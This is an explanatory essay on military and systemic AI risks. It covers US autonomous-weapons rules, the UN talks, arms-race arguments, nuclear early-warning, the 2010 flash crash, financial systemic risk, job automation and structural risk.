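Armies can lawfully use weapons that would be criminal in private hands, so the debate about autonomous weapons was mostly about what soldiers may delegate to a machine. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the directive as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The department issued the directive two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report calling for a ban on such weapons.

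The department sorted weapons by who selects the target and what the target is.

| Kind of weapon | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes in on a ship its operator chose | Ordinary approval |
| Autonomous and supervised, for local defence | A gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles | Ordinary approval, but people may not be the targets |
| Autonomous and non-lethal, against equipment | A jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt | Ordinary approval |
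| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches an area for enemy fighters and attacks them | Approval by three senior officials before development and again before use |

Local defence is an exception because several missiles may arrive at once, leaving no time to ask a person about each. For weapons in the last row, the three officials had to confirm, among other things, that lawyers had reviewed the weapon and that it had passed realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary of defense could waive every requirement except the legal review.

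The 2012 directive set out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that the directive neither prohibited nor encouraged their development. Its central requirement was that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Department did not define "appropriate", and it kept the wording when it updated the directive in 2023. The 2012 rules also excluded software for attacking computer networks, so a military version of the models that broke into the British test network would not have needed the three officials' approval.

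The Department of Defense treated a weapon attacking the wrong target mainly as an engineering failure, and listed causes ranging from coding errors to enemy hacking. It often used "loss of control" to mean that an unauthorised person might take over the weapon, while researchers who feared superintelligence used the phrase for a machine that nobody controls.

### The UN talks and the 2015 letter

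In 2013 Christof Heyns, an expert on unlawful killings who reported to the UN's human rights bodies, asked countries to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. Angela Kane, then the UN's high representative for disarmament, thought the subject "clearly belonged" with international security and pressed governments to move it there. In 2014 governments began informal talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Using this convention brought in diplomats who knew about weapons, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

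Progress was slow. According to Lawfare, the convention's members decided in December 2016 to set up a formal group of experts, which first met in November 2017. The American government complained that there was no common understanding of what an autonomous weapon was. Some states counted remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons, and others wanted "meaningful human control", a phrase the National Science and Technology Council criticised as undefined. The criticism was fair, but the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was no clearer.

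The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that by April 2018, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had explicitly rejected negotiating new law on fully autonomous weapons. About two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it yet. China told the campaign that it supported a ban on using these weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Under such a ban, a country could still build a full arsenal and have it ready to use if it later decided to break the ban.

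In July 2015, AI researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a conference in Buenos Aires. Signatories included Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets.

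In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers argued that armies could have autonomous weapons within years. If one major power pressed ahead, they wrote, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists and dictators would then buy them on the black market and use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The signatories also feared a public backlash against AI as a whole, and pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

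This argument depends as much on criminals and dictators as on armies. It is strongest for small drones, because cheap hobby models had allowed the Islamic State to launch attacks from the air by early 2018. It is much weaker for autonomous submarines, which no terrorist could afford to run. The signatories gave no evidence that a race would be inevitable, but they were about right on timing. In 2021 a UN panel reported that fighters in Libya had in 2020 used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way.

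### Would a ban save lives?

Opponents of a ban claimed that machines might fight more humanely than people. Gizmodo quoted the journalist Evan Ackerman, who argued that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing and that the real task was to make them ethical. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, some people thought developing armed robots might even be a moral duty, because the robots would commit fewer atrocities than soldiers.

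American diplomats made a similar argument in Geneva, where they submitted the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) to the expert group. A year later, the United States (2019) argued that the existing law of war provided a comprehensive framework. New technology could help armies obey that law, for example by automatically recording the location of unexploded munitions.

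Asaro (2015), in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, doubted that machines could reliably tell civilians from combatants. He may have been right in 2015, but image recognition was improving quickly, and a ban based only on this doubt would lose its justification once machines could reliably make the distinction.

The signatories of the 2015 letter had a more durable objection. They conceded that robots might reduce casualties for the army that owns them, but thought this would lower the threshold for going to war. Both sides could be right, because one was talking about deaths per attack and the other about the number of attacks. Nobody had good evidence for the size of either effect, but if autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths per attack and tripled the number of attacks, for example, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

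The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "reckless". He argued, among other things, that no robot can really kill without human intervention, a claim Toby Walsh answered in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation. Somebody always builds and launches the weapon, but an officer who launches a drone in the morning to search a district has not decided to kill the person it finds that afternoon. The campaigners wanted a human to make that decision.

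Another critic, Sam Wallace, thought a ban was as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, a reply that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, answered that the letter proposed a treaty rather than one-sided disarmament, and that treaties had curbed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The comparison overlooks how much harder a ban on autonomous weapons would be to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, but a drone that needs its operator's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and an army could turn the first into the second overnight by changing its software. The ban on blinding lasers, added to the same convention in 1995, is a closer precedent because governments agreed on it before the weapon was in general use. However, few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas any army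 whose enemy jams its radio links has a reason to want drones that can act alone.

In November 2026, governments at UN talks agreed to keep discussing autonomous weapons but made no firm commitment to restrict them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that it left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Both countries had already rejected new law in 2018. In their 2015 letter, researchers had expected the technology within years, but more than eleven years later diplomats still had no rules for it.

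### The fear of falling behind

Officials who feared a rival's lead saw having too little AI as the main danger. In its July 2017 plan, China's State Council described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry, research and public services, but it also calls for military uses and for sharing technology between civilian and military developers. The State Council also said that AI must remain safe and controllable.

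On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Newspapers repeated the phrase widely, but less often reported that he also spoke of threats that were hard to predict, said he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. Within days, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

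In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its *Interim Report* of November 2019 warned that the country could lose its military advantage and position as the world's leading innovator. The commissioners made leadership in AI a national security priority and called for the armed forces to adopt AI urgently. Most of their recommendations were about moving faster, but they recognised some of the risks of haste. They wanted the government to agree on how thoroughly to test a system before using it, and they listed damage to nuclear deterrence among the dangers.

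The argument for developing AI quickly is that a country may lose a war, or have to give in without one, if its enemy can find its ships sooner, break its codes and plan faster. The country's good intentions do not protect it if the enemy does not share them. In some versions of the argument, a lead in AI also makes it easier to produce better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. This resembles Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage, except that a government holds the advantage instead of a machine.

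It is less clear how close the race was. In 2018, a year after the plan that had caused so much alarm, Jeffrey Ding scored China's overall AI capacity at about half that of the United States in a study for the Future of Humanity Institute. If other laboratories can copy a new algorithm within weeks, as Brundage and colleagues reported, a lead in algorithms does not last long. Advantages in computer chips or skilled staff are harder to copy, so describing AI as a single race with one leader obscures what a country is ahead in.

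### Three arguments against racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even describing AI development as a race was dangerous. The language alone can make careful discussion harder and persuade other countries that they have to compete. An actual race gives developers a reason to neglect safety and may bring governments into conflict. If somebody wins, one group may end up with power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged researchers and governments to describe AI as a shared project for the common good.

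American politicians had made such a mistake before. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact well ahead, and satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The American build-up went ahead anyway, and the Soviet leaders then had to catch up.

That history shows that false fears can feed an arms race, but it does not show that every warning is false. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that countries and companies really were competing. If a government stops talking about a race while its rival keeps investing, it gains nothing unless the rival was mainly reacting to the talk. Their advice therefore works best where leaders exaggerate a rival's lead.

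In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued that military superiority does not guarantee security, because armed forces will lose control of some of what they build. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact with one another in ways that nobody has tested. Deterrence does not prevent accidents. If a rival's laboratory accidentally releases a pathogen or its software spreads through the world's computers, the leading country suffers too, however large its lead. Racing to stay ahead also gives the rival a reason to hurry.

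Danzig thought militaries could lose control of ordinary systems, not just superintelligent ones, when they use many of them under time pressure. He doubted the usual reassurance that a person will stay in charge, since that person often depends on information from the same machines and has only moments to act. He wanted American planners to estimate the risk of accidents in other countries' forces as well as their own, and to work with rivals as well as allies on ways to report and respond to them. On his argument, a government has a selfish reason to help its enemy build safer systems, but it can do so only if each side is willing to reveal something about its weapons.

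*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the American research organisation RAND, applied similar concerns to nuclear weapons, drawing on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, so countries hide missiles in submarines and on trucks. If AI could find these missiles by combining data from many sensors, a country that feared losing them might fire them early. It might do so even if the AI could not find them, as long as it believed that the AI might.

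Geist and Lohn also thought AI could make nuclear war less likely. Better analysis of sensor data could show a worried government that its rival was not preparing to attack. The experts at their workshops disagreed about whether AI would become good enough for any of this by 2040, and some worried more that an enemy would deceive or hack it.

### One early-warning system, two policies

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

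Suppose two nuclear rivals each have officers who spend ten minutes checking alarms from a warning system. One country replaces its officers with an AI system that takes one minute and can order a launch itself. A general in the other country who fears falling behind will want the same system, because a missile from a nearby submarine could land in about ten minutes, before the officers have finished checking, and destroy the country's missiles on the ground. An official who fears weapons without human control will want to keep the officers, even though they take nine minutes longer.

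The official's case depends on false alarms. If each system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years and officers catch 99 out of 100, a country with officers would launch by mistake about once every thousand years, and a country without them about once every ten. If both countries automate, one of them would start a war by mistake about every five years. Even this estimate assumes that the two systems do not affect each other, but each side's sensors are meant to detect the other's preparations to launch.

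The general would have the better argument if the AI system produced a false alarm only once in 10,000 years, but nobody could know that it was so reliable. Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train the system on, so in a real attack it would have to work in conditions its training had not covered.

The 2012 American rules on autonomous weapons help only partly. Their exception for attacks that leave no time to ask a person covers only local defence, such as that of a base or a ship, so it would not extend to an automatic nuclear launch system. However, a system that only warns, and leaves the launch order to a person, does not select targets and is arguably not a weapon, so the rules may not apply to it. If such a system gives the president one minute and a single recommendation, the president decides in name only, with no means of judging the warning false as Petrov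 did.

The two officials could still agree to use AI to give the officers clearer information sooner, and leave the launch to people. They could also put more missiles where a surprise attack cannot reach them, because a country that is sure it can strike back tomorrow does not need to decide within a minute. This is why Geist and Lohn worried about AI that finds submarines. A country that builds such a system to get ahead gives its rival a reason to automate launches.

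In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short public statement did not mention the warning systems those people would rely on.

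## Systemic risk: markets, jobs and competition

Two warning systems that react to each other could start a war that neither government wanted. Something similar but far less serious happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and some share prices collapsed for about twenty minutes. Financial regulators worried that AI would make such chain reactions more common. Economists worried about slower damage from automation taking jobs from the people least able to find others. Political scientists asked why competition leads careful people to take risks. All three groups described harm that could occur without superintelligence and often without malicious intent.

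### What systemic risk means in finance

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads until the financial system can no longer handle payments, loans and savings. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 billion, and B can absorb a loss of only $8 billion. If A fails, B fails too, and B's lenders then face losses even though they never dealt with A. Trouble can also spread between firms that owe each other nothing. If A sells its bonds quickly, their price falls, and every other bank that holds them loses money.

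After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created a council of regulators to watch for such risks, as Murphy and Bernier (2011) explained in *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's tasks include identifying dangers from the failure or ongoing activities of "large, interconnected" companies, according to its *2011 Annual Report* (2011). Connections matter as well as size because a large firm that owes little to others can fail without bringing them down.

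### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to work out what had happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their staffs' summary, dated 30 September.

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. The total value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., which left much less money to absorb a large sale.

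| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
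| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-Mini soon begins to recover |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Many firms' programs stop trading shares, and some shares change hands for a penny or for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund's program sold contracts at 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly it sold out. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would offer 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then raised the volume to 20,000 by passing contracts back and forth, it would offer 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies the core of the event as a loop in which selling raised the trading volume and the higher volume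 sped up the selling. The fund had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, compared with twenty minutes this time.

Very few traders produced much of the volume. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the day's E-Mini trading, counts 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 participants. The slides put the day's total at about 5.1 million contracts, of which the fund's sale was only about 1.5%. An order of that size would have mattered much less in a market with plenty of buyers.

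The fall spread to the stock market through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from small price differences between markets. They bought E-Minis, which had become cheap, and sold the corresponding shares. This normally keeps prices in the two markets aligned, but on 6 May it pushed share prices down too.

By 2:45, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate for CME Group, the exchange's owner, that the price then dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. That drop set off the five-second trading pause. CME Group (2010) later urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

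Shares kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data or news of a disaster they had missed. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that few buyers were left. Orders to sell at the market price then went to whatever offers to buy remained, including one-cent offers that firms posted only because the rules required them to quote a price at all times. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. Still, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

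The regulators learned from this that a pause helped when everyone in a market stopped together but did harm when firms stopped separately. In 2010 the SEC introduced a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and later extended it to more companies. The older market-wide halts had not taken effect on 6 May because their thresholds were too high.

Obama later worried about an algorithm good enough to bring down the stock market. In the flash crash of 2010, a trading program that followed one fixed rule and could not learn had already partly done this. The crash showed how trouble can spread between markets within minutes, but no bank failed and the main indices closed only about 3% lower, so it did not do the lasting damage that makes central bankers fear systemic risk.

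### Speed and scale

AAAI, the society of AI researchers, warned the White House in 2016 about the speed and scale of automated decisions. A loan officer with a mistaken idea about who repays may turn away a few hundred good customers a year, though a colleague may judge them differently. A bank that uses a model with the same mistake at every branch can turn away that many in an hour, without a second opinion. Speed also makes such errors harder to stop. A supervisor who noticed the trouble in the E-Mini at 2:45:13 would have had 15 seconds to understand it and act before the automatic pause.

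This concern applied to systems at any level of intelligence, including software already in use, so officials who thought superintelligence was fantasy could still take it seriously.

### Models that fail together

The Financial Stability Board's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) examined how machine learning might add to these problems, drawing on two workshops with banks, technology companies and industry bodies. The board described its work as horizon scanning because there was little data on how widely financial firms were using AI.

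One danger was that many firms would use similar models. Suppose ten lenders each use a credit model that has a 5% chance of badly misjudging the next recession. If the models are different and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in twenty. A supervisor who examined each lender separately would find a 5% risk either way and miss the difference. The board wrote that firms relying on the same data and strategies could react to a shock "as if it were a single node", even if there were thousands of them.

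Competition could lead investors to adopt the same strategies without anyone planning it. Investors look for strategies whose profits don't rise and fall with everyone else's, but when one of them finds such a strategy, others copy it and their profits become correlated. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board had no evidence that this was happening. It also noted that AI could have the opposite effect if hedge funds found more varied strategies or automated advisers tailored their advice to each customer.

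Another danger was dependence on a few suppliers. If a major provider of AI tools went bankrupt or had a serious technical failure, many banks could lose an essential service on the same day. The provider might also be a technology company that financial regulators had no authority to inspect. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which did not involve advanced AI, showed that one supplier's mistake can stop work at thousands of organisations at once. The supply of AI has since become concentrated, much as the board expected. By late 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

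The board also worried about decisions that nobody could explain. Many of the models were trained on data from years when markets were calm, so nobody knew how they would behave in a crisis. Users had little reason to mind that they did not understand a model as long as it made money. Once it did something strange, they might all use their "kill switches" at the same time, then wait for one another before turning their models back on.

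Share traders had done almost exactly this on the afternoon of the flash crash, which makes it the best supported of the board's predictions. It also complicates the engineers' advice, because an off switch makes a single cleaning robot safer, but hundreds of firms switching off their trading systems together can cause the collapse they are trying to avoid. Regulators need to know which firms would switch off together and whether any would keep trading.

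The board mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* only in a one-page annex on ethics, which also mentioned biased hiring and sentencing software. Because the board's remit was the financial system, it could describe serious dangers there without considering whether machines would ever surpass people.

One of its examples was insurance, where the harm would come from a change in who pays rather than from a spreading failure. More accurate predictions could allow insurers to charge each customer closer to the true cost of covering that person. Healthy people would pay less, while someone with an inherited risk of disease might no longer be able to afford a policy. The insurer may even be more stable than before.

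### Jobs at risk, and who would lose them

The White House took a similar view of employment. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which the Executive Office of the President published on 20 December 2016, cited two very different estimates of the share of American jobs that AI and computers might replace over the next decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated 47%, and researchers at the OECD estimated 9%.

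Frey and Osborne and the OECD researchers reached different estimates mostly because they counted different things. Frey and Osborne asked AI experts which occupations machines could take over, and counted everyone in those occupations. The OECD researchers looked at the separate tasks in each job. A bookkeeper, for example, enters figures, chases late payments and explains the accounts to the owner. If software can do only the first of these, the occupation may be classed as automatable even though most bookkeepers would keep their jobs and spend less time typing.

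The president's economists sorted Frey and Osborne's results by pay. They wrote that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% of those paying $20 to $40, and 4% of those paying more. They described these figures as shares of jobs in the text, but labeled them in the accompanying chart as median probabilities of automation, which is a different quantity. In separate estimates, the OECD found a similar pattern by education, with 44% of workers without a high-school diploma in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

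The economists also made their own estimate for driving, based on how much of the work in 3.7 million jobs consisted of driving. School bus drivers also look after children, so self-driving vehicles threatened only 30% to 40% of their jobs, compared with 80% to 100% of heavy-truck drivers' jobs. The economists estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs might disappear or change substantially. They did not count any new jobs, and they warned that the change could take decades.

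The Executive Office of the President noted that closing or shrinking businesses eliminated about 6% of American jobs every three months, while others created slightly more. By comparison, the highest estimate, 47% of jobs lost over twenty years, would mean losing about 0.6% every three months. But a waiter whose restaurant closes can look for work at another restaurant, whereas a truck driver replaced by a self-driving truck may find that every other haulage company has switched to self-driving trucks too. Workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed or a company moved still earned at least 10% less ten or more years later.

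The drafters expected the country as a whole to become richer, so they treated the harm as a matter of distribution. Machines that produce more with less labour increase the total available, so in principle the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Whether they do depends on policy. Rich countries that had adopted much the same technology had very different levels of inequality. Technology also did not always favour the educated, since nineteenth-century factories had replaced skilled weavers with machines and less skilled workers. The drafters therefore proposed schooling, retraining, stronger unemployment insurance, and payments to people who had to accept a lower wage. They did not propose slowing automation, and their first strategy was to invest in more AI.

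That reasoning assumes that most people will still have work to sell. In a box headed "The End of Work?", the report considered whether AI might replace human labour in general, in which case society would need a way other than wages to distribute what machines produced. The report called this speculative, and its covering letter stated that machines were unlikely to match human intelligence within twenty years. Its confidence about jobs therefore depended on the same forecast as the earlier report's confidence about superintelligence.

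### Structural risk

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. If a truck driver loses a job to a machine that works perfectly and whose owner means no harm, the loss fits neither category. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed a third perspective, called structural, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects the technology.

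They asked whether the chance of harm would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made that difference, it makes sense to speak of an accident or misuse. If the danger would have been about the same, the cause is structural. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which skier set it off.

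Their historical example was the railways of 1914. Some historians argue that Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which left leaders who feared attack little time to negotiate. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on this account they made a world war more likely. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

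AI could put pressure on a country to escalate a conflict if it fears that its hidden missiles can be found, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy in the same category of risk.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the system had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too often would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, the last person able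 to stop the car, but did not charge the company.

The Uber case also shows a weakness in the idea of structural risk, because calling the cause of the engineers' choice structural can sound like an excuse. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The later *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the categories overlap and that a category of risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries. It seems best to ask about accident, misuse and structure in every case. At Uber, the answers would include a disabled brake and engineers who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

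### The flash crash and a race to deploy

The flash crash looks like an accident if one focuses on the fund. "This is a case of sloppy order execution," the finance professor James Angel told the Los Angeles Times (2010). The fund had earlier made a sale at least as large that took account of price and time and caused no crash, which supports Angel's view.

A trader was also manipulating the market on 6 May. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, to push the price down. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash remains disputed, since he had done the same on many other days and the market did not collapse.

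Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, gave the structural view in *Crash Cart* (2010). He said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to anxious markets, a shortage of buyers and how quickly trouble spread between markets. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion, the answer depends on the period in question. A more patient fund manager would probably have prevented the crash of 6 May. But that would not have changed the thin market, the programs that reacted to volume or the separate pauses, and another large order could have triggered a similar crash later. Lawyers deciding who is liable for the crash can reasonably concentrate on the fund and Sarao, while a regulator who wants to prevent the next one has to change the market's rules.

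A race to deploy is a clearer case. Suppose two companies are about to launch rival AI systems that advise patients, and each can either test for six months or launch at once. If both do the same, they share the market and earn $50 million each. If only one launches at once, it earns $80 million and its rival earns $20 million. Whatever its rival does, a company earns $30 million more by launching at once. Both therefore do so, and each earns the same $50 million as if both had tested, but patients now depend on two untested products.

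When a patient is harmed, an engineer will find a fault and should repair it. But both companies will rush the next version too. If one appoints a more cautious chief executive, most patients will use the rival's untested product. A rule that makes both companies test protects patients and, in this example, costs neither company anything. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that structural risks call for shared rules and institutions. Governments in an arms race face similar incentives, but no authority above them can impose the rule.

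### Widespread harm and catastrophe

A global catastrophe means serious harm worldwide, and most of the harms in these documents are much less severe. The flash crash affected thousands of securities, but exchanges could cancel the worst trades the same evening. The financial crisis that began in 2007 was much worse and comes close to the definition, because it put tens of millions of people out of work and damaged economies on every continent. But governments could lend to banks and guarantee deposits, and most economies were growing again within a few years. An AI failure that stopped payments in many countries for weeks would be harder to contain, because people would soon have trouble buying food. The Financial Stability Board did not examine a failure that severe.

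The automation that the White House described in 2016 would be widespread but not catastrophic. It could ruin the lives of millions of people, and the damage would spread as displaced drivers competed for other jobs and pushed down wages there. But it would be slow enough for governments to respond, and the country would have more wealth to respond with. The end of paid work, by contrast, could cause lasting harm to humanity even if every machine followed its instructions. If people had nothing to sell and a few owners controlled the machines, most of the population would depend on the owners' goodwill or on a government that no longer needed their labour or taxes.

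Structural risks are defined by their cause and can be of any size. They include the death of one pedestrian in Arizona and a nuclear war that begins because each side fears losing its missiles. Of the dangers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed, nuclear war most clearly threatens a global catastrophe, and nobody could undo it afterwards. Competition can also raise the chance of other catastrophes. If the fears about superintelligence are justified, a company racing its competitors has less time to discover this before it turns the system on.

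### What "systemic risk" came to mean

The EU AI Act of 2024 redefined systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant effect on the European market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model's developer to the companies and people who use it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

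The legal meaning still involves spreading, but it ties the risk to powerful individual models, whereas financial regulators look at the connections between firms. A risk can therefore be systemic under one definition and not the other. If a hundred banks used small, specialised trading programs that all sold when prices fell, a central banker would see a systemic risk, but it would not count as one under the Act because no general-purpose model is involved. The selling program of 2010 would not count either. If one very capable model could teach a terrorist to make a nerve agent, that would be a systemic risk under the Act, although a financial regulator would see no chain of failing institutions. The four risks in the European code of practice are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before 2020, writers had discussed most of these as misuse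 or as the danger from superintelligence, and had seldom called them systemic.

Central banks kept the older meaning of "systemic risk" and applied it to the financing of AI. By November 2026 the Bank of England was warning in its Financial Stability Report that borrowing to build AI was adding to risks in the financial system. Some of this financing is circular. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, so a loss at one soon becomes a loss at the other.

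The Financial Stability Board had worried in 2017 about what AI systems might do inside banks. The Bank of England's warning was about loans and share prices that depend on AI companies making the profits investors expect, so it would apply even if no bank used AI. Investors in those companies would lose money if AI turned out less capable than they had hoped.

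## How government and technical concerns differed

The answers to a White House request in the summer of 2016 do not show a clear split between the concerns of government and those of AI researchers. Companies, learned societies, civil rights groups, think tanks and institutes that study human extinction all advised the same officials on the same list of topics. The people who built AI systems disagreed with one another about as sharply as any of them disagreed with the government. The official reports, by contrast, can give the impression that governments worried about jobs, bias and security while AI researchers worried about losing control of machines.

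### Who answered the White House

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 27 June, listed eleven topics, from legal questions to prizes for inventors. One of them was safety and control. Responses of up to 2,000 words were due by 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials who ran the project, reported 161 responses in September. The Office published the full text of the responses as *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

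Those 161 entries came from fewer than 161 respondents. One student's comment and the answer from Google's X laboratory each appear twice, and one man sent three comments. Some entries are only a line or two long. A self-described truck driver warned that AI would take his job, and another person recommended "Clarke's three laws", apparently meaning Isaac Asimov's. Organisations also wrote with their own interests in mind. Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI developers use, recommended faster hardware and did not discuss safety. The collection is good evidence of the arguments people were willing to make to the government in public, but not of how common each view was.

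### Companies and business groups

Some company researchers raised long-term dangers. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues at OpenAI, writing with the journalist Jack Clark, asked for public money for research on systems that learn what their users want. They hoped to address the problem early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". They gave this one paragraph and wrote more about attacks on existing systems. An altered image that fools one model often fools others, so attackers can practise on their own model without access to the one they want to attack.

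The OpenAI group also told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that AI would eventually make most people "permanently unemployable". They gave no date but expected some of the change to be sudden. They wanted the government to plan for it as it plans for natural disasters and terrorist attacks. Their forecast was much more pessimistic than the one the president's economists published that December.

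DeepMind's answer, written by Sean Legassick, did not mention superintelligence, although two of the company's founders had spoken about the danger elsewhere. Legassick asked for compulsory ethics courses in computer science degrees, research on unfair algorithms, and a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He thought it would take several decades for AI to begin taking into account the social and cultural context that people use in their judgements. That was too pessimistic, since language models were doing a good deal of this by 2023.

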